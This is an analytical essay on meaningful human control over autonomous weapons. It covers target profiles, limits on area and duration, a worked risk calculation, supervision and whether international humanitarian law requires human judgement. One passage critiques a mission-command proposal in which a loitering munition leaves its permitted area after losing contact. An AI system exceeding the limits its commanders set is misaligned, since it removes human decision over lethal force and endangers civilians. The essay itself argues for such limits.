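Some hard cases already exist. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines, some of which have existed for decades. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, list defences for vehicles, ships and bases that many nations operate in automatic modes, under human supervision, so that simultaneous threats do not overwhelm the crew.

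ICRAC's conditions would rule out most of these and many other weapons. Horowitz and Scharre, whom Crootof quotes, observe that people have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody has ever been able to call back a thrown rock. In Just Security, they conclude that a definition that rules out many weapons armies have used for decades without controversy must fail to capture what is new about autonomy.

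This is a good argument against ICRAC's list, but Horowitz and Scharre derived their components from existing weapons, so it is unsurprising that existing weapons pass. A lack of controversy about a weapon doesn't establish that people control it well. Patriot was an accepted system before it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. A better conclusion might be that an accepted type of weapon can pass in one use and fail in another.

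iPRAW, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, gave the GGE an example in 2019 that shows why. It described two systems, both of which select and engage targets without human intervention. One intercepts incoming munitions. The other does this too, but also fires back at the place the munitions came from. According to iPRAW, good design and continued supervision could give people meaningful control over the interception. The counterattack requires something more, namely that someone understands the situation at the source of the fire and makes a legal judgement before the system shoots.

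The reason lies in how much the target profile settles in advance. A shell in flight is a threat wherever it came from, and a sensor can measure its speed and path. The launcher may stand in a forest or in the yard of a hospital, and the path of the shell does not reveal which. (Interception has risks too. Lundgren and Wood note that debris from an intercepted target can fall on inhabited areas.)

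A definition based only on functions cannot distinguish iPRAW's two systems. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that in arms control "meaningful human control" means control over the critical functions of selecting and engaging targets. Both systems fail this test if a person must select each target, and both may pass if supervision is enough. Horowitz and Scharre's second component does distinguish them, as does tracking, because an operator may know enough to make the interception lawful but too little to make the counterattack lawful. This is a strong reason to define control by what people need to know about a particular use of force. iPRAW also told delegates that efforts to distinguish automation from autonomy risked becoming a distraction.

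### Threshold or degree

A treaty needs a line between permitted and forbidden weapons, but most elements of control are matters of degree. Article 36 says it uses "meaningful" to express a threshold. It also holds that control declines as a weapon operates over a larger area or for longer, when the environments are equally complex.

Article 36 gives the example of an attack on a group of fighting vehicles. If they are close together in an area that the commander knows, a weapon that strikes each of them in turn may be acceptable. If the same vehicles are spread over an ever wider area, which the commander knows less and less about, he will at some point no longer know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. Nobody can say exactly how wide the area must be for this to happen. Article 36 admits that neither existing law nor its own four elements immediately provide the answer.

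States can still set a threshold despite borderline cases like this. The danger of driving also rises gradually with speed, and the law still sets limits. But states have to choose the line, because studying the concept of control more closely will not reveal it. The same applies to reliability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a probabilistic system can satisfy tracking, but say that someone may need to set a reasonable threshold for how reliable it must be.

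It is also unclear whether strength in one element of control can make up for weakness in another. A manufacturer could prove that a munition recognises a certain radar 99.9% of the time, and the operator could still not know who is standing next to the radar. Article 36 describes its elements as adding up to an overall level of control, but it also wants each one tested for sufficiency. Separate tests seem right, at least for information about the surroundings, which better target recognition cannot replace.

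### Operator, commander or organisation

Crootof distinguishes the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the commander who orders a particular attack, and the individual who carries out the order. Each exercises a kind of control, and neither states nor scholars have agreed whose control counts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report one proposal under which NATO's existing targeting procedures, if followed properly, preserve meaningful control. Others insist that a human operator must initiate each attack with a decision made close to the time it happens.

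Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, argued in 2019 for looking beyond the operator. Targeting is divided among many people. Analysts find and study the target, lawyers advise, planners choose the weapon and the time, a commander approves, and someone else fires. A pilot who drops a guided bomb through cloud onto coordinates received before take-off can't see the target and may know little about it. Judged by the pilot's knowledge, this routine attack with an ordinary bomb lacks meaningful human control, which would be a strange conclusion if thirty people had spent a week examining the building. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* quotes Ekelhof's complaint that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the operational context.

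The complaint applies to much of the literature. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes most accounts of control over autonomous weapons as standards for a designated operator, such as a military commander. But accepting Ekelhof's point also carries a danger, because an organisation can distribute control so widely that nobody has it. The analyst assumes the lawyer will check, the lawyer assumes the analyst's facts are right, and the man with the list assumes both have done their work.

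Article 36 has a good reply, which is that many people and machines may produce the information, but understanding of the objective, the weapon and the context must come together at some point so that someone can make an informed judgement. Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* adds that control has to work before, during and after use, and at the lowest tactical level as well as in strategic plans. The thirty people who examined the building meet this demand if one of them put the findings together and judged that particular attack, but not if headquarters merely approved a month's campaign. iPRAW also thought that its idea of control, which combines understanding of the situation with options to intervene, could extend to distributed authority.

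Tracing helps to identify who may be responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airliners whose collision-avoidance systems take over in a split second. A pilot cannot deliberate then, but has a duty to check beforehand that the system will allow him to do what he ought to do. He relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for this check, and if they failed in their duties, responsibility may lie with them. The inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found something similar. The crew had a minute, while others had had months to narrow the software's criteria and provide the missing codes. It is less clear that any of these people understood how the parts would combine. If nobody did, the system failed the tracing condition before anyone fired.

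### Process or result

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) describes a hypothetical arrow with stabilisers that return it to the path a human programmed. No human controls the arrow in flight, but it does what the human intended. The stabilisers take no control away from the archer, who could not steer an ordinary arrow after releasing it. If we judge control by results, they increase it.

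Article 36 would resist generalising from the arrow. It prefers "meaningful" to "effective" partly because it regards "effective" as driven by outcomes. Its underlying argument is that the law of war places its obligations on people. A machine that reacts to the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle carries out a process whose consequences a commander has tried to anticipate, and it applies no legal rule. On this view, the law requires a human judgement about each attack, however good the machine's record.

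Crootof judges definitions of human control by their results. She would treat distinction, proportionality and precautions as minimum requirements, and reject any definition that puts human control ahead of the safety of soldiers and civilians. Suppose a commander can send either a precision-guided munition or a crewed bomber. The crew might have more control near the target, but the munition keeps them out of danger and may do less damage around the target. A rule that pushed the commander towards the bomber could cause deaths that human control was meant to prevent. She expects autonomous weapons to offer similar benefits.

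That last step is an empirical claim, and "precision" can mean either hitting the aim point or choosing the right target. A bomb that lands within a metre of its aim point is precise in the first sense even if it hits the wrong house. iPRAW therefore asked states for examples in which autonomy had improved the selection of targets as well as the accuracy of the hit. Such evidence for a particular kind of target would make Crootof's argument very strong for that kind of target. It would not show that a person had controlled the attack, though it might show that less control was better, which is a different and more honest argument.

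Tracking falls between the two approaches because it tests what the system would have done across a range of circumstances, rather than what the operator was thinking or what happened on the day. Kozlovski identifies a gap in this test when reasons do not favour a single action. For example, a weapon might be able to strike either a very dangerous launcher near a farmhouse or a less dangerous one standing alone. Two conscientious commanders might choose differently without either being mistaken. If software chooses, it may weigh every relevant reason, but no person will have decided whether to put the farmhouse at risk. A person's judgement seems to matter most in such cases, and a system's good record cannot replace it because there is no single correct choice.

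Control does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals.

### Is a vague standard useful?

The word "meaningful" doesn't settle any of these disputes, but Crootof thinks its vagueness may be a strength. States often agree on a broad principle first and work out its content later. For example, they agreed that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. Similarly, the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and on unnecessary suffering are clear in extreme cases and leave room for good-faith disagreement about the rest. A flexible rule can also adapt to unforeseen technology, and states would gradually clarify its meaning through their own weapons reviews.

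Article 36 defends the word "meaningful" on slightly different grounds. It argues that any adjective, whether "appropriate", "sufficient" or "necessary", would be vague until states worked out what it required, so it considers objections to "meaningful" beside the point. It has also called the phrase "meaningful human control" a "placeholder". In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook supports a requirement of meaningful human control but calls the standard "useless, and potentially harmful" unless someone refines it, and he proposes a three-factor test.

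Crootof imagines one state that thinks control requires informed human approval of every action, another that thinks a veto is enough, and a third that is satisfied with the original programming. All three could sign the same treaty. The third could then field weapons that the first believes the treaty forbids, and each would say it was complying. The vague phrase would help them agree on a text, but it would postpone the dispute until one of them had weapons to defend.

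A vague definition of control does less harm if a court, a review body or consistent state practice can narrow its meaning after signature. In the CCW, a state that benefits from the ambiguity can block attempts to remove it. Delegates could reduce this risk by agreeing on the elements of control and leaving only their application open. Amoroso and Tamburrini take this approach in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, deriving people's obligations from the law of war, the need for someone to be responsible, and human dignity.

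Crootof points out that adding detail to a definition moves the disagreement without ending it. States that adopted Horowitz and Scharre's components would go on to argue about "sufficient information" and proper training. Engineers have a similar complaint about the philosophical account. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on AI development, found that nobody had yet described the general properties a system needs to satisfy tracking and tracing in different settings. Still, officers and lawyers can use evidence to argue about whether six-hour-old photographs are sufficient, which is harder to do when the dispute is over the word "meaningful".

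### Command instead of control

A more radical criticism is that control defeats the purpose of autonomy. Armies want autonomous systems for situations where people can't take part because events move too fast, the enemy jams communications, or there are too many machines for each to have an operator. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) find it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict their autonomy to meet a control requirement. An enemy can also attack a permanent link to an operator. Crootof makes a related point about cyber defence, where waiting for a human to approve every action could be dangerous.

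Hepworth and colleagues propose to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023) had introduced the term, along with "advance control directives". Before deployment, people would specify what an autonomous system may do in a range of scenarios, much as patients tell doctors in advance what treatment they would accept. Hepworth and colleagues build instead on mission command, which they would extend to machines. Under this philosophy, which has Prussian origins and has been adopted by NATO, a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it.

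In a worked example of casualty evacuation, a commander tells a driverless vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to hospital by a partly concealed route, and to report back with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour on its own initiative. The commander approves the decision afterwards, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

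Most people would want the vehicle to take the detour, but that example involves no attack. Hepworth and colleagues offer the idea for all military AI, including autonomous weapons. Suppose the loitering munition replaces the vehicle. The officer has confined it to the square and told it to ask before leaving. The radar drives out of the square, the link fails, and the munition follows because its mission was to destroy the radar. The commander's approval now comes after people may have died in a place that nobody had examined. iPRAW instead wanted the use of force to stop immediately when a system fails.

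The comparison with human subordinates has limits too. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, but they argue that a commander can have well-founded confidence in a machine that engineers have tested and certified within set bounds. That confidence may be enough for driving. However, a lieutenant who exceeds his orders can understand the reasons for them, and can face a court martial if he was wrong. A machine can do neither, so the limits set on it must provide the restraint that conscience and discipline provide in a person.

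The disagreement is partly about words. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator has direct oversight and can intervene. That fits ICRAC's list, but Horowitz and Scharre require no intervention after launch, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that high autonomy is compatible with human control. An officer who understands a weapon and confines it to limits that it cannot exceed has commanded it, and on most accounts has also controlled it. The proposals diverge when the machine may loosen its own limits if it loses contact and calculates that the mission requires it, so that the person's decision no longer determines the limits of the force.

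The claim that control defeats the purpose of autonomy is strongest for interceptors, whose targets are usually munitions, and much weaker for attacks on buildings, which usually leave time for checking. iPRAW also denied that autonomy and control always conflict, since newer systems can send more frequent updates and let people intervene sooner. In some cases they will conflict, and a control requirement will then make a weapon slower or forbid it. States may refuse to accept this military disadvantage, but a requirement that never restricted a useful weapon would have almost no effect.

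## Control exercised before launch: limits on targets, area and time

Decisions made before launch can give a person control over a weapon he does not aim. For example, an officer who sends a loitering munition to destroy a radar may be unable to steer it or call it back, but he has decided where it will search and for how long, and he knows which signal will trigger it. If a weapon can strike more than once, its user can also limit the number of attacks. Many weapons have some means of stopping them.

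Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply it to a "what". A gunner picks a place and a moment because he believes the target will be there, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon picks a kind of thing, and the weapon strikes wherever and whenever its sensors detect something that matches that description. To control the weapon, the user has to know what else could match and keep the weapon away from those things.

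### Target profiles in operation

A target profile can be as simple as a minimum weight. A typical anti-personnel mine goes off when anything heavier than about 10 kg compresses its spring. It is meant for soldiers, but a child or a goat is also heavy enough. An anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150 kg, which rules out most people on foot, but a school bus will set it off just as a tank will. Other weapons respond to the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of a missile.

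Article 36 points out that a very narrow target profile may miss real targets, because the sensor readings from a real tank do not always match the tank in the profile closely enough. A wider profile misses fewer tanks but hits more things that are not tanks. An army that wants to avoid misses will therefore want a wide profile, and must then be stricter about where it uses the weapon.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy armoured vehicles with a weapon that responds to the heat of any vehicle engine. Civilian cars on the same road also fit its target profile, even though he intends to hit only armoured vehicles. He therefore can't judge the likely civilian harm unless he knows what the weapon's sensors respond to.

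Limiting a weapon's targets before launch gives no control if its target profile can change afterward, because the user may then be unable to predict what it will strike. The advocacy group Article 36 proposes prohibiting weapons that can change their target profiles. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of December 2025, reaches a similar conclusion about weapons whose machine learning alters how they function after activation.

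### Three groups of measures

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sorts the available measures into three groups. It was a joint project of the ICRC and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

Some measures restrict the weapon itself by limiting the type of target and the target profile, the area and duration of the search, and the type and number of munitions. A user may also be able to load a list of schools and hospitals that the weapon must not strike. Fail-safe mechanisms make the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or crosses a boundary. These measures improve predictability by reducing the number of possible outcomes, but the user cannot learn from them whether something within the limits has changed since launch.

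Other measures change the environment. Air-defence crews use radio to keep civilian aircraft and ships out of the area where their weapon is active, and armies fence minefields and put up warning signs. When these measures work, the user's beliefs about the area at launch stay true for longer, and even a weapon with a fairly crude target profile may do little harm. But Boulanin and colleagues note that fences and signs failed to protect civilians from landmines, and a town is much harder to empty than a stretch of sea.

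The remaining group is human-machine interaction, in which a person watches the weapon and can veto a strike or switch the weapon off. This hardly improves the forecast at launch, but it lets someone correct the result if the forecast is wrong. To do so, the person needs a working link, enough time and a useful view of the target. A person can decide better from video of a truck and the people around it than from a symbol on a radar screen. Delay matters too, because a weapon can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes to respond to a command.

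Boulanin and colleagues expect nearly every use to need all three kinds of control, with more of one where another is weak. If the enemy is likely to jam the link to the operator, for instance, the limits on targets and area should be tighter.

### A calculation

A simple model shows how area and time affect the risk. Let E be the expected number of civilian vehicles that the weapon mistakes for targets:

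E = f × d × A × (1 + rT)

Here f is the chance that the weapon mistakes a given civilian vehicle for a target, d is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and A is the area in square kilometres. The turnover, r, is the number of new arrivals per hour as a share of the vehicles present, and T is the time in hours. The area starts with d × A vehicles, and the bracket adds those that arrive later. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − e^(−E).

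The numbers here are invented. Let f be 0.01, d be 2 and r be 0.5.

| Area | Time | E | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km² | half an hour | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 4 km² | 6 hours | 0.32 | about 27% |
| 100 km² | half an hour | 2.5 | about 92% |
| 100 km² | 6 hours | 8 | over 99.9% |

The weapon is the same in every row and correctly classifies 99% of the civilian vehicles it examines. A high test score is therefore little guide to the danger of an attack unless the area and duration are also known.

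Area matters more than time in this example because only half the vehicles are replaced each hour. Extending the period from half an hour to six hours multiplies E by 3.2, while the larger area multiplies it by 25. On a busy road, where the vehicles might be replaced twenty times an hour, the longer period would multiply E by 11.

The formula rests on assumptions that are not quite realistic. It assumes that the vehicles are evenly spread, that each has the same small chance of a false match, independently of the others, and that the weapon examines each vehicle exactly once. Civilian trucks of the same model may travel together, and a weapon that misidentifies one is likely to misidentify the rest, so errors would come in clusters. A weapon that circles for hours also examines the same parked truck many times, and each examination may be another chance for a false match.

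E does not include harm to people near a genuine target. For the radar munition, f might be almost zero, since civilian vehicles do not emit that signal. Its 100 km² square could still be too large, because the real radar might stop beside the school.

The ICRC demands that commanders who activate an autonomous weapon judge beforehand whether every strike it could make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The model helps show the scale of this task. The weapon would encounter about 10 civilian vehicles in the smallest case and about 800 in the largest, and nobody can foresee where each of them will be. The ICRC concludes that commanders can make this assessment only under strict limits.

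### What a cap on attacks changes

The weapon in the table could attack every vehicle it matched. Now suppose that it may attack only once, that the area also contains two genuine targets, and that the weapon is equally likely to meet any matching vehicle first. In the smallest case, the chance that it hits a civilian vehicle falls from about 10% to about 3%. In the largest, the chance falls from near certainty to about 78%. That is still terrible, but the weapon can hit at most one civilian vehicle, compared with an average of eight before.

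The cap on attacks has to suit the number of real targets. If the commander allows five attacks when only two targets are present, and the weapon makes all five without striking either target twice, at least three will hit something else. A commander who doesn't know how many targets there are can't set the cap well and should probably set it low.

### When the limits fail

Conditions can change after launch. If a column of refugees drives into the 4 km² area and raises the density from 2 vehicles per square kilometre to 50, E for the half-hour attack rises from 0.1 to 2.5. The chance of a false match rises from about 10% to about 92%, even though the weapon is still within every limit the commander set. A house can also stop being a lawful target when soldiers leave it, and a sensor would not register any change.

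Human Rights Watch argued in a May 2025 statement that preset limits become less effective the further in advance they are set. It wants a person to exercise control at the time of the attack, because the balance between civilian harm and military advantage can shift quickly. A shorter time limit partly meets this objection because it leaves less time for the scene to change, but a civilian bus could still arrive within a ten-minute limit.

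A wide target profile can cancel the benefit of a small area. If the weapon responds to any warm engine, f is close to 1. It then produces about 10 false matches in half an hour in the 4 km² area, more than the original weapon produced in 100 km² over six hours. The enemy can also change f. The ICRC mentions deception, electronic countermeasures, weather and darkness as factors that may affect what the sensors detect. A figure from the test range may therefore be too optimistic on a battlefield where the enemy is trying to fool the weapon.

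If the enemy jams the link, the weapon can't be recalled, and what it does next depends on earlier instructions. If it is set to stop when it loses contact, the enemy can disable it by jamming, so commanders will be tempted to let it carry on. They can then recall it only until the enemy jams the link. Boulanin and colleagues would prepare for jamming with fail-safe mechanisms and restrictions on the type of target. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) welcomes deactivation and self-destruction as ways to limit duration, area and scale, but warns delegates against treating them as a solution in themselves.

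Swarms make these calculations less reliable. A limit of one attack per munition still allows a swarm of twenty to make twenty attacks. The munitions may also share information, so one false match could spread to the others. The ICRC points out that complex swarms can show behaviour that emerges only from the interaction of their members, and that predictions about them will rest on probabilities. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects, and considers complex swarms that rely on machine learning likely to be indiscriminate by nature.

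Most of these limits are settings that can be loosened. A commander who sets the timer to half an hour today can set it to six hours tomorrow. Human Rights Watch recalls that supporters of cluster munitions said they would be safe against tanks in a desert, but that states which acquired them then repeatedly used them in cities and towns. This is a reason to build some limits into the weapon, so that a user in a hurry cannot change them. Adjustable limits still have some value, because a rule on area or duration would make looser use a violation.

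### Is live supervision needed as well?

At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, Boulanin and colleagues found experts divided into two schools. One saw the difficulties as technical and argued that users will need to do less during an attack as weapons become more sophisticated. In this view, users need only take feasible precautions to avoid or reduce civilian harm once they have lawfully chosen the weapon. The other school held that the law requires human judgement about the context of an attack, however capable the machine. Both accepted the three groups of measures as a minimum, so they disagreed mostly about how much supervision a good machine could replace.

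American policy leaves room for the first view, since Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve weapons that work without supervision.

There are good practical arguments for relying on limits. People supervise machines badly for long periods, and Boulanin and colleagues quote an officer in charge of Patriot batteries who complained that the work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Supervision also takes a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's formula of one person per vehicle and one per payload, plus one safety officer. By this formula, ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people, and a hundred would need 201.

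The calculation also supports the case for limits, up to a point, because good limits can reduce the risk more than a good supervisor can. If a supervisor stops 90% of the false matches, which is generous given the results of experiments on automation bias, E for the 100 km² attack over six hours falls from 8 to 0.8, and the chance of at least one wrongful strike is still about 55%. For the 4 km² attack over half an hour, the risk is about 10% even without a supervisor.

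But that comparison depends on the estimates being right. When the refugees drive into the area, the commander's density estimate is wrong, and only someone who can see them has a chance to cancel the attack. Under IHL, attackers who find out that their target is not a military objective must call off the attack or suspend it. A commander who receives no information after launch can't find this out. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two at a place that someone chose. A loitering munition may search for hours and strike somewhere its user never considered.

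Human Rights Watch says the control a kill switch provides depends on how long the operator has to intervene. If a munition begins its dive four seconds before impact and the video arrives three seconds late, the switch is close to worthless. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that if a person merely approves whatever the machine proposes, the weapon may be an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled.

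Whether a weapon needs live supervision should therefore depend on its target. Approving each shot against incoming missiles is usually impractical, but a crew can watch the system and switch it off when friendly aircraft approach. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a weapon used against objects might need no live supervision in some narrow circumstances, if the other two groups of measures make its user certain enough that it will not endanger protected people or objects. A torpedo that responds to one type of warship in waters without civilian traffic might qualify. They think the user's assumptions about a bridge, whose status depends on who is using it, cannot remain valid without real-time controls.

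For weapons that target people, they would want supervision or even remote control in all circumstances. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons of this kind outright. A soldier who puts down his rifle to surrender may produce nearly the same sensor readings as one who is about to raise it, and a soldier who is wounded can become protected within seconds. Limits on area and time do little to protect a surrendering soldier, because he is where the commander expected the enemy to be.

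The ICRC would require effective human supervision of all other autonomous weapons, with timely intervention and deactivation, or self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary. It reports that human operators already supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, with the obvious exception of mines. A supervision rule would therefore change little for ship and vehicle defences. It would mainly constrain weapons that search for targets far from their users, where the enemy can jam the communications link and the situation has the most time to change.

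### Objects that are military by nature

Under IHL, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars generally qualify by nature. A hill may qualify because of its location, a hotel because troops are sleeping in it, and a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it. The ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature.

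Its main reason is that their status is more stable. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. A person who launches a weapon at the bus in the morning could be right that it is a military target and still kill civilians when the weapon strikes in the afternoon. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object between launch and impact.

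Such objects are also easier for sensors to recognise. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature of a certain military submarine is less likely to strike a merchant ship. But if soldiers drive ordinary utility trucks, a profile that fits their trucks will also fit those of fleeing civilians. In the calculation, the restriction keeps f low and makes it less likely to change during the attack.

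The ICRC adds that armed forces already use autonomous weapons mainly in this way, so states could agree on the restriction before they develop weapons for other targets. The restriction appeared in earlier Geneva drafts but not in the July 2026 draft, and the ICRC asked states to restore it.

The restriction alone would not make an attack safe. A tank may be parked beside a school, or its crew may be trying to surrender. The legal category also differs from the target profile. A commander can intend to attack only tanks, as the rule requires, but use a sensor that also responds to tractors. He still needs to use a narrow profile, limit the area and consider who may be close to the tank.

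The rule would also have a military disadvantage. Many armed groups fight from pickup trucks, which arguably are not military by nature, even with a machine gun mounted on the back. An enemy who knew the rule might move more soldiers into civilian vehicles, which would put other people in similar vehicles at greater risk. But the rule would restrict only autonomous weapons, so an army could still attack a truck with a weapon aimed by a person who had looked at that particular truck and decided it was a lawful target.

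## Whether the law already requires human control, and who answers for a strike

Many lawyers think the main treaties on the conduct of war require human control in substance, though the treaties do not require it by name. They argue that IHL places its duties on people, and that some of those duties, above all proportionality and precautions, call for a judgement about a particular attack. In their view, an army therefore may not use a weapon that leaves nobody able to make that judgement. The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons sets out a version of this argument. The American government and several scholars reject parts of it.

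### Duties that fall on people

The ICRC observes that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can obey the law only through human decisions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on targeting, assigns duties of precaution to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also states that distinction and proportionality bind persons, not weapons.

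Article 57's wording is limited evidence that the law requires human control. The ICRC itself insists that a human always decides to launch the weapon, even if people speak of the machine "deciding", so every autonomous attack has a person who bears the duty. The legal scholar Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, also doubts that Article 57 reserves a role for human judgement. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, delegates debated the wording as a question of rank. They worried that it would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, and Switzerland announced that it would apply the duties only to high commands.

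### Judgements about a particular attack

Whether anyone judges "a particular attack" depends on what counts as one. Suppose an officer launches a weapon that will strike five trucks over two hours. This could be one attack or five, and it could begin at launch or when the sensors pick out a truck. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree, but it holds that each engagement is a separate attack and that all of them begin at activation, because nobody can assess the attack after that. It points out that under the CCW's amended protocol on mines, several of the rules on attacks start to apply when a mine is laid, not when someone steps on it.

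How the strikes are counted matters for proportionality. Suppose four of them would hurt nobody and the fifth would kill six civilians. If the trucks are unrelated, the commander has to weigh six deaths against one truck. If they carry the radars of a single air-defence network, the ICRC accepts that he may assess the value of each strike in light of the larger operation against that network, and the same six deaths might not be excessive. The value of destroying the trucks therefore depends on the commander's plan, so software cannot assess it just by counting them.

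Other judgements depend on context that a sensor is unlikely to capture. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is doing it to help the enemy, but not if he is doing it for personal gain, though his movements could be identical. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate, while Belgium and France take it as surrender. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who sees a further problem for systems that learn from labelled examples. The legal terms may be deliberately vague so that commanders can argue about a decision afterwards, in which case nobody can supply precise labels.

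Jensen nevertheless finds no insurmountable legal obstacle here. In his view, Article 57 prescribes an analysis, and a future weapon might perform it as well as a person or better. He wants the legal standard to be the "best application possible", not the "best application humanly possible". A soldier watching the thief can't read his mind any more than a machine can, but the soldier can shout a warning, wait, or remember what an informant told him that morning. Jensen's standard would require a machine to do all of this at least as well.

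### From judgement to control

The weakest link, I would say to a lawyer defending the argument, is the last one.

A commander may be able to judge the weapon instead of the target. If a weapon responds only to one naval radar and there are no civilian ships in the area, he can conclude at launch that whatever it strikes will be a lawful target. The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, provided a person assesses whether they do so well enough for the attack to be lawful. Tim McFarland, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), sees no rules of IHL that "necessarily preclude a degree of reliance on machines". They differ over when a judgement about the machine can replace one about the target. Such a judgement is enough for warships in a sea empty of civilian ships, but not for soldiers, because they may surrender after launch.

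A duty to keep someone watching is harder to derive. Attackers have to take only feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible in the circumstances. A commander who has no link to his weapon could say that cancelling the strike was not feasible. The ICRC replies that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse him from a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If a remotely piloted drone could have done the same job and let someone call off the strike, the law may require him to use the drone. This argument is persuasive where a drone is available. But feasibility also depends on military considerations, so the law might not require him to send a crew into heavy anti-aircraft fire so that someone could call off the strike.

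IHL therefore seems to require that someone understand the weapon and the area well enough at launch to judge every strike it might make. It also seems to require supervision where that is feasible and would spare civilians. It does not clearly require a person to approve each target.

*Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, Lena Trabucco's Just Security summary of three articles she published in *International Law Studies* in 2025, describes human control as a series of judgements by different people. Developers choose the training data and design the interface; commanders set the area, targets and duration; and operators guide, observe and stop the weapon. Trabucco thinks a commander's constraints can matter more than a last-minute intervention. This is a convincing description of where influence lies, but a developer cannot weigh the military advantage of an attack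 that takes place years after they chose the training data. Developers can supply information for the proportionality judgement, which a commander or operator still has to make.

### The case that IHL regulates results

Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, took the opposing view in a 2019 speech that Jensen quotes, saying that "there is nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". Ney argued that treaties on the law of war aim at distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, and that human control can be a useful means to these ends but should not be an end in itself. In a 2018 working paper for the GGE, the United States similarly argued that the key issue was whether machines help to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Britain told the GGE in 2019 that direct human involvement in every detailed action might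 be neither practical nor desirable. Greece and Germany, by contrast, thought that the law does require a degree of human control over selecting and engaging targets.

The American position still requires a responsible commander to use the weapon lawfully, and most of the ICRC's reasoning is compatible with that. Jensen goes further and would let the machine perform the legal analysis itself. A state could accept the American papers and still reject his conclusion.

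Ney's account of the treaties has at least one exception. A 1907 Hague convention prohibited unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Ney could answer that control was still only a means to the delegates' aim of protecting shipping. But the delegates made control a legal condition, which is what supporters of a control clause want today.

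### What turns on the answer

A hypothetical weapon that nobody can supervise wrongly strikes two civilian vehicles in every thousand engagements, while human crews wrongly strike five. If control is only a way to comply with IHL, a commander may use this weapon, and the duty to choose means that minimise civilian harm might even require it. If control is a separate requirement, the commander may not use it, and the people who wrote the requirement have to accept that more civilians will die in some battles as a result.

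A clause that only restates IHL would clarify the law without adding new duties. This would help because, as the ICRC notes, states disagree about which limits follow from the present rules. But that disagreement also means that some governments would see a clause intended as a restatement as new law. A state that reads the law as Ney does would find that the ICRC's version forbids things it had thought lawful. Some governments, including Türkiye, are wary of new legal standards, so drafters have an incentive to present every limit they want as existing law.

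### Dignity, mercy and the Martens clause

The ethical argument for control applies even if machines make no mistakes. Human Rights Watch holds that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, and that an algorithm that selects people for death reduces them to data points. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that justice relies on human reason and so cannot be delegated to an automated process.

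Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, see a problem with both claims. If programmers and commanders set up a weapon to attack only lawful targets, it is unclear how their decision differs morally from that of a soldier who fires at coordinates from headquarters. An artillery shell does not understand the value of a life either. Some writers answer that soldiers can feel compassion, but soldiers can also feel anger and take revenge, and a machine does neither.

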